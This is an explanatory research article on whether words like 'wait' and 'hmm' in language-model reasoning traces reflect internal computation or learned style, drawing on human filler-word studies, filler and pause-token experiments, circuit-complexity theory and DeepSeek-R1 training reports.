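# Whether hesitation markers in language model output reflect computation or a learned conversational habit

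## What hesitation markers are and what each explanation predicts

Hesitation markers are words or phrases, such as "wait", "hmm", "um" and "let me think", that would suggest a person was pausing, doubting or stalling. Language models often write them, most of all in the long reasoning that many models now produce before they answer. There are two competing explanations. Under the computation hypothesis, a hesitation marker reflects or allows further processing inside the model. Under the habit hypothesis, it is a style that the model learned from its training text and is independent of any such processing.

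Suppose a model has to work out how many boxes of 12 pencils a school must buy for 150 pupils. An invented example of its working-out:

> Each pupil needs a pencil, so that makes 150, and a box holds 12. Hmm, let me think. 150 ÷ 12 = 12.5, so 12 boxes. Wait, 12 boxes hold only 144 pencils, and six pupils would go without. The school needs 13 boxes.

We can't safely assume that the model paused over the division, rounded the wrong way and caught the slip, as we would if a person had written these notes. The "hmm" may have appeared because the division was hard for the model, or only because "hmm" often comes before a calculation in similar text. The "wait" is harder to explain. The model may have detected the mistake internally and produced the word as a result. Or it may have produced the word out of habit, then checked its work because a check usually follows "wait" in writing. It might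 also have reached 13 boxes without writing "wait".

### How a model comes to write "hmm"

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the network runs once over the text so far, in what is called a forward pass, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. The pick is usually a random draw weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling.

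In the pencil example, the model might have given "Wait" a probability of 0.3 in the pass just before the word appeared. Sampling would then have picked something else on most other runs of the same problem. An internal state of doubt, if there is one, can therefore only raise or lower the probability of "wait", so a single "wait" is a noisy sign of doubt even on the most favourable view.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long working-out, called a reasoning trace, before its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers that covers GPT-5.5, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for these traces. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes how the company's model Claude uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. This description applies to traces as a whole, and a trace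 could do all of this even if its "wait"s and "hmm"s contributed nothing.

Users of the big commercial models mostly can't read the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic never returns it. A different model summarizes it, and recent Claude models omit even the summary unless a developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers a summary on request, and Google offers optional "thought summaries" for Gemini.

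The tone of a summary may come from whatever wrote the summary, not from the trace. OpenAI's sample summary for a question about the capital of France includes the remark that it might be nice to add a hint of the city's charm. A reader cannot tell whether the underlying trace contained anything similar. Outside researchers who want to count or delete a "wait" therefore need models whose traces they can read, such as the gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the full trace from these models, a feature that the company's hosted models lack.

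### Why a model's "hmm" is not like a person's

When a person says "um", the sound fills a gap that would otherwise be silent while they keep searching for the next word.

In an ordinary language model, each forward pass sends the text through the same layers, the successive stages of calculation that make up the network, so the pass that leads to "hmm" takes about as much processing as the pass that leads to "12". Processing increases gradually as the text gets longer, because each pass has more text to process, but the choice of word makes no difference. The network does nothing between passes, so a pause after "hmm" would not bring the model closer to solving the pencil problem.

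Unlike a person, who can think in silence, a model gets another pass only by writing another token. The pass that processes "hmm" has access to the whole problem, and later passes can read its intermediate results. So although "hmm" doesn't fill time while the model works elsewhere, the model could do useful work in the pass that processes it. Researchers have tested whether models benefit from such passes by placing filler tokens, which have no useful content (dots, for example), before the answer.

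### The dispute over "um" and "uh"

Psychologists of language have long argued about what hesitation markers in human speech reflect, and they have had to distinguish several things that a word like "reflect" can mean.

Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, argue that "uh" and "um" are English words with meanings. Speakers say "uh" to announce a delay they expect to be minor, and "um" to announce one they expect to be major. On the rival view, both sounds are involuntary symptoms of trouble planning speech. Clark and Fox Tree's main evidence came from the London–Lund corpus, transcripts of 50 face-to-face conversations among British adults. They used only speakers who did not know they were being recorded. A further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time.

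An earlier experiment by Smith and Clark gives more direct evidence about the speaker's internal state. Twenty-five students each answered 40 questions, such as in which sport the Stanley Cup is awarded. Their answers came an average of 8.83 seconds after the question when they began with "um", 2.65 seconds when they began with "uh", and 2.23 seconds when they used no filler. While still searching for an answer, the students seem to have had some idea of how long the search would take.

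Clark and Fox Tree also argue that etiquette affects how often people use fillers, which would not happen if fillers were a mere symptom. Lecturers at Columbia University used 3.23 fillers a minute in lectures and 5.18 in interviews, even though they paused more in the lectures. The recorded inaugural speeches of US presidents between 1940 and 1996 contain none. People who spoke in time to a metronome produced 2.06 a minute, compared with 8.98 when they spoke freely at the same overall rate. Fillers also differ between languages. Japanese speakers say "eto" and "ano", Spanish speakers say "este", and people often carry the fillers of their first language into their second.

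Corley and Stewart disagreed in 2008. They accepted that listeners are highly sensitive to hesitations but saw little evidence that speakers produce them intentionally, or that they are words in the usual sense. In their 2014 reply to several critics, *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, Clark and Fox Tree objected that Corley and Stewart had relied only on studies of comprehension, and that what a speaker was doing cannot be inferred from how listeners react. Their favourite evidence is that speakers often run "the" and "uh" together as "thee-yuh". A speaker surprised by trouble would already have said "thuh", so whoever says "thee-yuh" must have planned the "uh" before starting on "the".

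One experiment on production goes against the view that hesitations are messages. If they are, speakers should hesitate more when someone is listening. Finlayson and Corley (2012), in *Disfluency in dialogue*, had 20 students name pictures, once alone and once for a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The students hesitated more over hard pictures than easy ones, but the partner made no reliable difference. They hesitated over 18% of the hard pictures when alone and 23% with the partner, and over 9% of the easy ones in both conditions.

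The partner did affect the students' choice of words. When the partner had used an unusual name for an object, the students used it 47% of the time, compared with 11% for the same objects when they were alone. A second experiment with blurred pictures showed the same pattern. Finlayson and Corley compare hesitation to smoke from a fire, which nobody chooses to produce.

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that each "um" is a deliberate message, but it rests on few "um"s. Most of the hesitations counted were silences and drawn-out syllables, and the first experiment yielded only 32 cases of "uh" and "um" combined. Clark and Fox Tree had also found their contrast between the two words in monologues, where nobody is waiting for a turn. Speakers in the habit of announcing delays may keep doing it when they are alone.

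The claim about timing has held up in part. In the Language Log post *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?*, the linguist Mark Liberman repeated the count on a large collection of American telephone calls containing 21,076 "um"s and 68,991 "uh"s. Silence followed "um" 74% of the time and "uh" 49% of the time, but the silences were almost equally long after either word.

In their reply, Clark and Fox Tree pointed out that "um" takes longer to say than "uh" and is part of the delay. They also complained that Liberman had combined silences between clauses, where pausing is normal, with silences inside them. In their own corpus, speakers put "um" before 4% of the shortest silences inside clauses and 21% of the longest.

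### What carries over to models

Both camps agree that "um" accompanies trouble in planning. They disagree about whether the speaker intends it as a signal, though they differ less on this than it may seem. Clark and Fox Tree assume that speakers are usually unaware of choosing between "uh", "um" and silence. *Filled Pauses Produced by Autistic Adults Differ in Prosodic Realisation* (Wehrle, Grice and Vogeley, 2023) describes filled pauses as typically signalling hesitation or uncertainty, but rarely conscious or deliberate. For language models, we can set intention aside, because a "wait" could be a good guide to an internal state whether or not a model can mean anything by it.

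A hesitation marker can be learned and still have a function. Japanese children have to learn "eto" and English children "um", yet in Smith and Clark's experiment "um" signaled to the questioner that the answer was several seconds away. Similarly, finding the source of a model's "wait" in web pages, another model's traces or a later stage of training would not show that the word does nothing, since a model learns everything it writes, including long division. The habit hypothesis also claims that the marker is independent of internal processing, and only a study of what happens around the word can establish that.

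In human speech, personal style and the formality of the occasion can outweigh any effect of difficulty on how often people use fillers. Among speakers in the London–Lund corpus who produced at least a thousand words, the rate ranged from 1.2 to 88.5 fillers per thousand words. The Columbia lecturers paused more and said "um" less. Similarly, a reasoning model that writes "wait" ten times as often as another is not necessarily ten times as doubtful. Comparisons within one model, on problems of the same type, are much more informative.

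Models learn largely from written text, and people who write "um" mostly do so on purpose. Clark and Fox Tree remark in a footnote that experienced users of email and chat do this extensively. Many of the "um"s and "hmm"s in a model's training text therefore never accompanied a real delay, which counts somewhat in favour of the habit hypothesis from the start.

### Three questions in place of one

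Asking whether a marker "reflects computation" bundles together three questions, and they can have different answers.

*Does an internal state trigger the marker?* In the pencil example, the question is whether the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute during a pass, already carried some sign of the mistake when the text had reached "so 12 boxes", and whether that sign made "Wait" more likely. Researchers can count how often markers appear near errors and hard steps, but these counts are weak evidence on their own because hard problems also produce longer traces with different wording. A probe, a small classifier trained to read information such as the coming answer from the activations, provides more direct evidence.

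A hesitation marker may change what follows even if no internal state triggered it. To test this, an experimenter can insert "Wait" at a random point in a trace, so that the model has to continue a text containing the word. A suppression test does the opposite and prevents the model from writing chosen words, either by instruction or by setting their probability to zero. A truncation test cuts the trace at some point and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already gives the corrected answer, "13", when the trace is cut just before "Wait", the word cannot have caused the correction.

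If hesitation markers help because the added length gives the model useful computation, the word's meaning is irrelevant and a row of dots would work as well. In *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition*, Corley and Hartsuiker (2011) asked whether "um" helps human listeners because it signals something or because it delays the next word. Participants pressed a button for the picture a recorded voice named, and they responded faster when a delay came directly before the name than when an equal delay came earlier in the instruction. Delay alone could therefore explain what looks like the effect of a word. In models, comparing "hmm" with a meaningless filler similarly separates the effect of the word's meaning from that of the added length.

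| Question | Computation hypothesis predicts | Habit hypothesis predicts | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an internal state trigger the marker? | Markers gather where the model is uncertain or has gone wrong, and the activations just before them show it | Markers follow topic, phrasing and position in the text, and add no information about the model's state beyond these | Statistics of reasoning traces; probes on the activations before the marker |
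| Does the marker change what follows? | Suppression leads to fewer corrections and more wrong answers; insertion leads to new checks | The reasoning and the answer stay the same with or without the marker | Suppression; insertion; truncation tests before and after the marker |
| Does the added length give useful computation? | Extra tokens raise accuracy even when they have no content | Extra tokens without content make no difference | Filler tokens; theory of what extra passes allow |

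The habit column gives the strict form of the hypothesis. In a looser and more plausible version, the model writes "wait" out of habit, with no doubt behind it, but then processes that "wait" like any other text and produces the check that usually comes next. The answers for this version would be no, yes and no. For smoke, in Finlayson and Corley's sense, they would be yes, no and no. For an "um" that a designer scripts into a voice assistant's replies, all three might be no.

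These mixed cases limit what any single experiment can establish. If accuracy rises after an experimenter inserts "Wait", the word can steer the model, but the model may still write "wait" unprompted for reasons unrelated to doubt. If a probe predicts "wait" from the activations, the marker may have a real internal cause and still not affect the answer.

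## Whether extra tokens give a model extra computation

The most literal form of the computation hypothesis is that producing extra tokens gives a model useful additional forward passes. Researchers have tested this mostly with dots and other filler tokens.

### Parallel work and serial work

Nearly all language models are transformers, which compute a set of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Through attention, a token's activations can draw on those of the same token and all earlier tokens in the layer below. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's activations in the top layer. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) point out in *Think Before You Speak* that a model given K tokens of text therefore computes K sets of activations per layer before the next token, and that this limit is arbitrary. Appending M meaningless tokens raises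 the number to K + M.

If a toy model with 4 layers has to answer a 10-token question immediately, it computes 4 × 10 = 40 sets of activations. Counting each layer as one step, the longest chain of steps that each depend on the one before is 4. Adding five dots after the question raises the total to 4 × 15 = 60 sets, but the longest chain is still 4 because the top layer's result at one dot can't reach the bottom layer at the next. The dots therefore add parallel work (calculations done side by side) without adding serial work (calculations done in sequence).

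Suppose instead that the model writes five tokens of working. It again computes 60 sets of activations, but now each token depends on the output at the top of one column and becomes the input at the bottom of the next. The second pass can therefore use a number from the first. Reaching the answer takes six passes, so the longest chain is 6 × 4 = 24 steps.

It makes no difference who writes the dots, because if the next token will be a dot whatever the network computes, the dot carries no result forward. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses the term *opaque serial depth* for the length of the longest chain of dependent steps between two points that a person can read, such as two written tokens. In the toy model, this depth is 4 in all three cases. A calculation that needs a longer chain has to pass through written tokens.

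A hesitation marker falls somewhere between a dot and a line of working. It can carry some information because the model could have written something else. In the pencil example, the top layer might detect a problem only after "so 12 boxes". Writing "Wait" would pass that one fact to the bottom layer of the next pass, and all the layers could then use it. This benefit would come from the word's content, so a dot that the model was going to write anyway could not provide it.

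Tokens that look like filler can carry a lot of the information a model uses to reason. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to write short strings of reserved tokens instead of reasoning in English. The models did about as well as with written reasoning on mathematics, instruction-following and questions that combine several facts, while using up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. The strings would look like gibberish to a reader, but because the model picks each token, they can add serial steps of computation that a fixed row of dots cannot.

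### Early tests with dots and pause tokens

The first results were negative. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots. Goyal and colleagues report that this did not help. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, from the same year, Sachan put unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before the answer and found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

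One possible reason is that these models had never learned to use the extra columns. Goyal and colleagues therefore added a pause token to the vocabulary and trained with it from the start. During pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, they inserted pauses at random until they made up 10% of each sequence. During finetuning, the shorter training on a particular task, they placed 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer.

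The one-billion-parameter model improved on eight of nine tasks when pauses were used in both pretraining and finetuning. Its exact-answer score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, and its score on CommonsenseQA rose by 8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When pauses were used in finetuning alone, the gains were smaller and limited to about five tasks, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. When they were used in pretraining alone, only two tasks clearly improved, so most of the benefit came from the delay before the answer, not from better pretraining.

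These models never learned when to pause, because the training objective skipped the pause tokens and the experimenters decided how many to insert. By contrast, a model learns to produce "hmm", but nobody trains it to use the extra computation at that token's position. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) describes a later method that puts pauses at the ends of sentences and trains the model to predict them, though the paper's own method again leaves them out of the objective.

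Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, chose 3SUM as a task on which dots ought to help. The model is given a list of items and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three items add up to 10, as do the second digits, and both sums end in 0. Each pair of items can be checked independently, so the model can check them all in parallel. One dot can add one pair, and the next layer can check whether a third item brings every digit to zero.

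"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on 10 million examples of a task that asks whether any three items in a list sum to zero, modulo 10. On lists of 12 items, the version given a string of dots before the answer reached 100% accuracy, while the version without them reached 66%, close to chance, even after five times as many training steps. On a related task about pairs, the best runs scored 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written working.

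The dots helped the model compute its answers. Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with each increase in the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the original number.

But the skill was hard to teach. Half the training examples had to show written working that broke the problem into independent pairs. A model trained on dots alone scored about 71% on lists of 14, no better than with no dots at all. When the written examples were serial, with later steps depending on earlier results, the model learned nothing useful about dots in eight of nine runs. Most reasoning that people write down is serial. This suggests that a model trained on ordinary text would have little opportunity to learn how to use meaningless tokens.

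### What theory allows

Complexity theorists describe a transformer's limits by comparing it with a circuit of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates, and its size is the number of gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth is constant and their size grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. These circuits can use gates that test whether enough of their inputs are on. AC0 is a smaller class, whose circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates.

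A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. Pfau and colleagues explain that adding a polynomial number of filler tokens doesn't change this, because the tokens make the equivalent circuit larger but not deeper. Theorists believe that some problems lie outside TC0, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. If so, no feasible number of filler tokens will let a transformer solve those problems for every input size, but enough written reasoning will.

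Fillers do help within that limit. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, prove this for models with a fixed number of layers, fixed numerical precision, and a width that grows with the logarithm of the input length. A polynomial number of pause tokens lets these models compute every function in AC0, whereas without them they can compute only some of those functions.

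In the construction, some pause tokens represent gates in a circuit and others represent the wires between gates. One transformer layer copies values onto the wires, and the next combines them at the gates, so two transformer layers simulate one layer of the circuit. Without pause tokens, the model has too few token positions to simulate the larger circuits. A circuit of some fixed polynomial size can reproduce everything the model does without pause tokens, and some problems in AC0 need more gates than that.

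The proof lets the designer choose different weights for every input length. For models generated by a single efficient procedure, London and Kanade prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers and a number of pauses that grows faster than any polynomial. If precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, pause tokens let the models compute every function in TC0, but the strict gap is proved only for fixed precision. The construction also stores the circuit's wiring in the positional encodings, and a trained model would have to learn a similar arrangement.

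A two-layer transformer learned parity, which is deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, when it had pause tokens, but appeared unable to learn it without them.

Neither paper shows that fillers can replace depth. London and Kanade show that, however many layers a model has, some deeper model can do more, even when both have polynomially many pauses. *Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a matching result by Merrill and Sabharwal for models that run the same layers repeatedly. With a constant number of repeats and polynomially many fillers, these models recognize exactly uniform TC0, the version of TC0 in which a simple rule generates the circuits. If the number of repeats grows as (log n)^d, where n is the input length and d is at least 1, they recognize exactly uniform TC^d, whose circuits grow deeper at the same rate.

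### Models that gain without special training

The early negative results do not hold for some newer models. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested about 20 models on 907 fairly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic. The models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. When the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 51.0% of the competition problems, up from 45.2% without them, and Opus 4 solved 44.0%, up from 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each gained about 7 points. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 showed no measurable gain.

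Repeating the problem five times worked about as well for the strongest models and better for several weaker ones. This is less surprising, because the model reads every word of the repeated copies after it has seen the whole question.

Greenblatt's tests on Opus 4.5 are the best evidence that the tokens themselves matter and the description of them doesn't. A prompt that promises "extra space to process the problem" might encourage a model to try harder, so Greenblatt varied the wording. Calling the numbers "distractor tokens" left the score at 51.1%, and giving no explanation left it at 50.4%. Promising the numbers and then leaving them out gave 45.8%, almost exactly the baseline. Lorem ipsum filler text worked as well as counting, and dots scored a point lower.

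The benefit depends heavily on the task. DeepSeek V3 barely gained in the same tests, but in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), filler nearly doubled its accuracy on small systems of equations, from 31.1% to 61.0%. Filler also raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Kimi K2 gained on similar tasks, but Qwen 3 480B, which is of roughly comparable scale, hardly did. Filler placed before the question had no effect, as expected if the extra token positions must attend to the question to help.

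Brauer and colleagues also used the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into the token the network would produce if it stopped there. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, one number appeared at the early dots and the other at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, usually both numbers were present but the sum was missing.

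To test whether the model used these values, they copied the activations over 100 dots from one question into the model's run on another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. With equations, copying the activations changed the model's answer in about 35% of cases but produced the first question's answer in only 6%. The dots therefore influence the result, although they may hold only part of the calculation.

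Where and when the intermediate values form also fits the distinction between parallel and serial computation. When the model solved the equations with dots as filler, the values formed in the same order of layers as in a model with no filler, but across more columns. In written reasoning, each value formed just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues treat this as a visual comparison on one task, not as proof that the two procedures differ.

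Other results suggest that extra computation is not the whole explanation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models counting sequences and tried 17 kinds of filler on some of them. On multiplication without examples, counting raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B from 57.3% to 60.9%. The gain remained when they blocked the filler from attending to any earlier tokens. Without access to the question, the filler tokens could not contribute computation about it, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing positions or how attention spreads over the text. The paper also cites Shi and colleagues (2025), who attributed gains from meaningless tokens to a general shift in activations and reproduced the gains by intervening on the model as it ran.

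The same doubt applies to small models. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted spaces, dots, dashes and similar filler characters into prompts for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest gained the most, up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, and the larger Qwen models gained little. The 12.4-point gain was the best result from many combinations of filler character and number of fillers. Beyond 1,024 fillers, accuracy usually fell to around 20%, about what guessing gives. The larger gains in small models are also hard to reconcile with the other tests, in which strong models gained and weak ones mostly did not, so these may be two different effects.

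The table gives accuracy in per cent for a selection of models that had to answer without written reasoning.

| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Generated arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 | Greenblatt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generated arithmetic | 43.2 | 56.8 | Greenblatt |
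| Gemini 3 Pro | Generated arithmetic | 53.2 | 31.8 | Greenblatt |
| GPT-5.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 33.2 | 30.9 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 98.5 | 100.0 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3 | Competition problems | 28.2 | 30.4 | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Systems of equations | 18.4 | 36.4 | Brauer and colleagues |
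| Llama 4 Maverick | Four-digit multiplication | 77.0 | 82.7 | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | Four-digit multiplication | 69.6 | 69.2 | Baherwani and colleagues |

The steep fall for Gemini 3 Pro is odd because repeating the same arithmetic problems raised its score to 68.3%. The largest published gain, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, is probably misleading. The model often wrote out its reasoning despite the ban on doing so. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, and the remaining ones may have been to easier problems.

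### From dots to "hmm"

None of these experiments compares "hmm" with a neutral filler of the same length. The closest test is by Baherwani and colleagues, whose 17 fillers included a word that means delay, "pause", repeated many times. It helped Opus 4.5 no more than counting did, raising its score to 80.7% on multiplication, against 81.8% for counting, and to 52.5% on arithmetic, against 57.0%. Opus 4.5 scored about a point higher when it wrote the "pause"s itself than when the experimenters supplied them. In experiments by Brauer and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 also improved from 28.7% to 39.2% on equations when it wrote 25 dots. Filler that a model writes itself can therefore help, at least when the prompt asks for it.

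Ordinary words used as filler can disrupt a model's answers in ways that dots mostly don't. With about 100 tokens of each filler, repeated "pause" lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score by 78.9 points, while ellipses raised it by 1.4. Lists of animals and fruits lowered the score from 90.6% to zero, and the model gave very long answers instead of short ones. "Hmm" might well have a similar effect, since people so often write out their reasoning after it. An experimenter testing whether "hmm" itself adds computation would have to keep the model from reasoning aloud, whereas forcing a model to continue with "wait" is a way to get more reasoning from it.

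The filler experiments put dozens or hundreds of tokens before an answer that the model must give at once. "Hmm, let me think" would add about five tokens to a reasoning trace that may run to 5,000, where every ordinary word already supplies a column. The returns from extra tokens also diminish. In Greenblatt's competition problems, counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5's score by 3.8 points, and continuing to 300 added only another 2. If traces behave the same way, a few more columns should make very little difference unless they come when the model is short of computation.

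Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, could in principle teach it to produce filler tokens when they improve its answers. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-235B. The model soon came to strongly favor some fillers over others, but training produced no benefit from fillers that lasted at test time. The experiment used only one model, which had already shown little benefit from fillers on these tasks.

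So a "hmm" could give a model some parallel computation, but these studies don't show that it does. Researchers could test this directly by taking traces that contain "hmm", replacing each "hmm" with a neutral filler of the same length in some runs and deleting it in others, and comparing how often the model reaches the right answer.

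## How models acquire the phrases in training

Much of the interest in "wait" goes back to a training run in which nobody showed the model how to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this model, R1-Zero. Its developers took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model (one that has had only pretraining), and trained it further by reinforcement learning alone. They rewarded it only for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags.

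### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Partway through, while solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek described this as the model learning to rethink. However, the second attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did, and the published example breaks off before the answer.

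Three experts chose ten reflective words for the report, including "wait", "but", "mistake" and "check". R1-Zero's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

Responses grew much longer over the same training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's responses on MATH, a set of competition problems, were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek counted words per response, the added length could account for the whole five- to sevenfold rise. It explains the late surge in "wait" less easily. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the surge. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

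DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed, got its chatty tone from edited reasoning traces. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more in the same way. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on the results before its reinforcement learning, mainly because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. In its report, DeepSeek says that R1's vivid reasoning patterns primarily reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". One later training example is a trace for a short poem about tentacles, with a "Hmm" before a remark about the plot twist. At least some of R1's hesitation is therefore a designed style, but the rewriting can't explain the "wait"s in R1-Zero's output, because R1-Zero came first.

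### What a reward for correct answers does to a phrase

R1-Zero's training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each question 16 times and scores every attempt relative to the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the pencil problem end in the correct answer, 13, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, regardless of how much each token contributed to the answer.

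If all 16 attempts contain one "hmm" that doesn't affect the answer, the pushes on it are 4 × 1.73 upward and 12 × 0.58 downward, which cancel out. Rewarding correct answers therefore has no systematic effect on how common such a phrase becomes. It may still become more or less common by chance, because 16 attempts are a small sample. If attempts with a "wait" reach 13 more often than attempts without one, "wait" gets a net push upward.

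Liu and colleagues found that GRPO can also favour padding. The version they analyse divides each attempt's score by its length, so each token in a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in one of 100. Among correct attempts, the same division favours short ones. When they removed it (along with the division by the standard deviation) and trained a small Qwen2.5 model, wrong responses became substantially shorter without a loss in performance. They did not count hesitation markers, but a wrong answer can get longer when a "wait" starts another fruitless pass.

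### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Base models can produce self-reflection without the reinforcement learning used to train R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, and nearly all of the models wrote self-reflective phrases. On a question about Pascal's Triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base produced "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction looks like an imitation of informal human writing. The most common phrases also differed by family. Llama models often wrote "think again", whereas Qwen2.5 models more often wrote "double-check" and "re-evaluate". Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data are responsible.

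They then asked whether self-reflection helped R1-Zero. For each question that had produced some self-reflection, they sampled 100 responses and compared the accuracy of those with and without it. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate, which is roughly what we would see if self-reflection and accuracy were unrelated. But R1-Zero may reflect mainly on attempts that have already gone wrong, in which case equal accuracy would mean that reflection had corrected some of them.

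Other work suggests that a base model can respond usefully to the word "Wait" in its prompt. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), models still in pretraining received faulty reasoning followed by "Wait," and could then identify the error.

The word and the behaviour can also occur separately. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list of keywords because it produced too many false positives, so their counts for Qwen2.5 are mostly of other phrases. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted "wait" itself at successive stages of training. They examined 18 runs in which a base model that almost never wrote the word went straight to reinforcement learning. Median accuracy gains on MATH-500, a selection from MATH, were 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. "Hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. By contrast, 13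 of 14 models acquired "wait" when developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces.

The table gives some of the rates that Kou and colleagues measured, before and after each kind of training.

| Model | Training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8 → 91.4 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning only | under 0.01 → 0.29 | 71.2 → 79.0 |
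| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on traces | under 0.01 → 3.25 | 35.8 → 89.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.04 → 4.03 | 0.1 → 35.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3 → 84.9 |
| MiMo-7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.95 → 6.62 | 65.8 → 76.4 |

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses selected data, and OLMo-3's data included reasoning traces. General-Reasoner is the only exception among the 18 runs. Kou and colleagues think the word may have been latent in its base model, whose pretraining included synthetic and reasoning-heavy text.

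These comparisons are observational, and the models differ in more than their exposure to "wait". The models also have at most 32 billion parameters, far fewer than R1-Zero. Still, the pattern fits R1-Zero, whose base model already wrote "wait" occasionally. It also shows that models can make large gains in mathematics without writing the word.

### What the base model brings to training

Whether the base model checks its work and abandons failing approaches seems to matter more. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in the same way on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen checked its work and backtracked from the start, while Llama hardly did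 either. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

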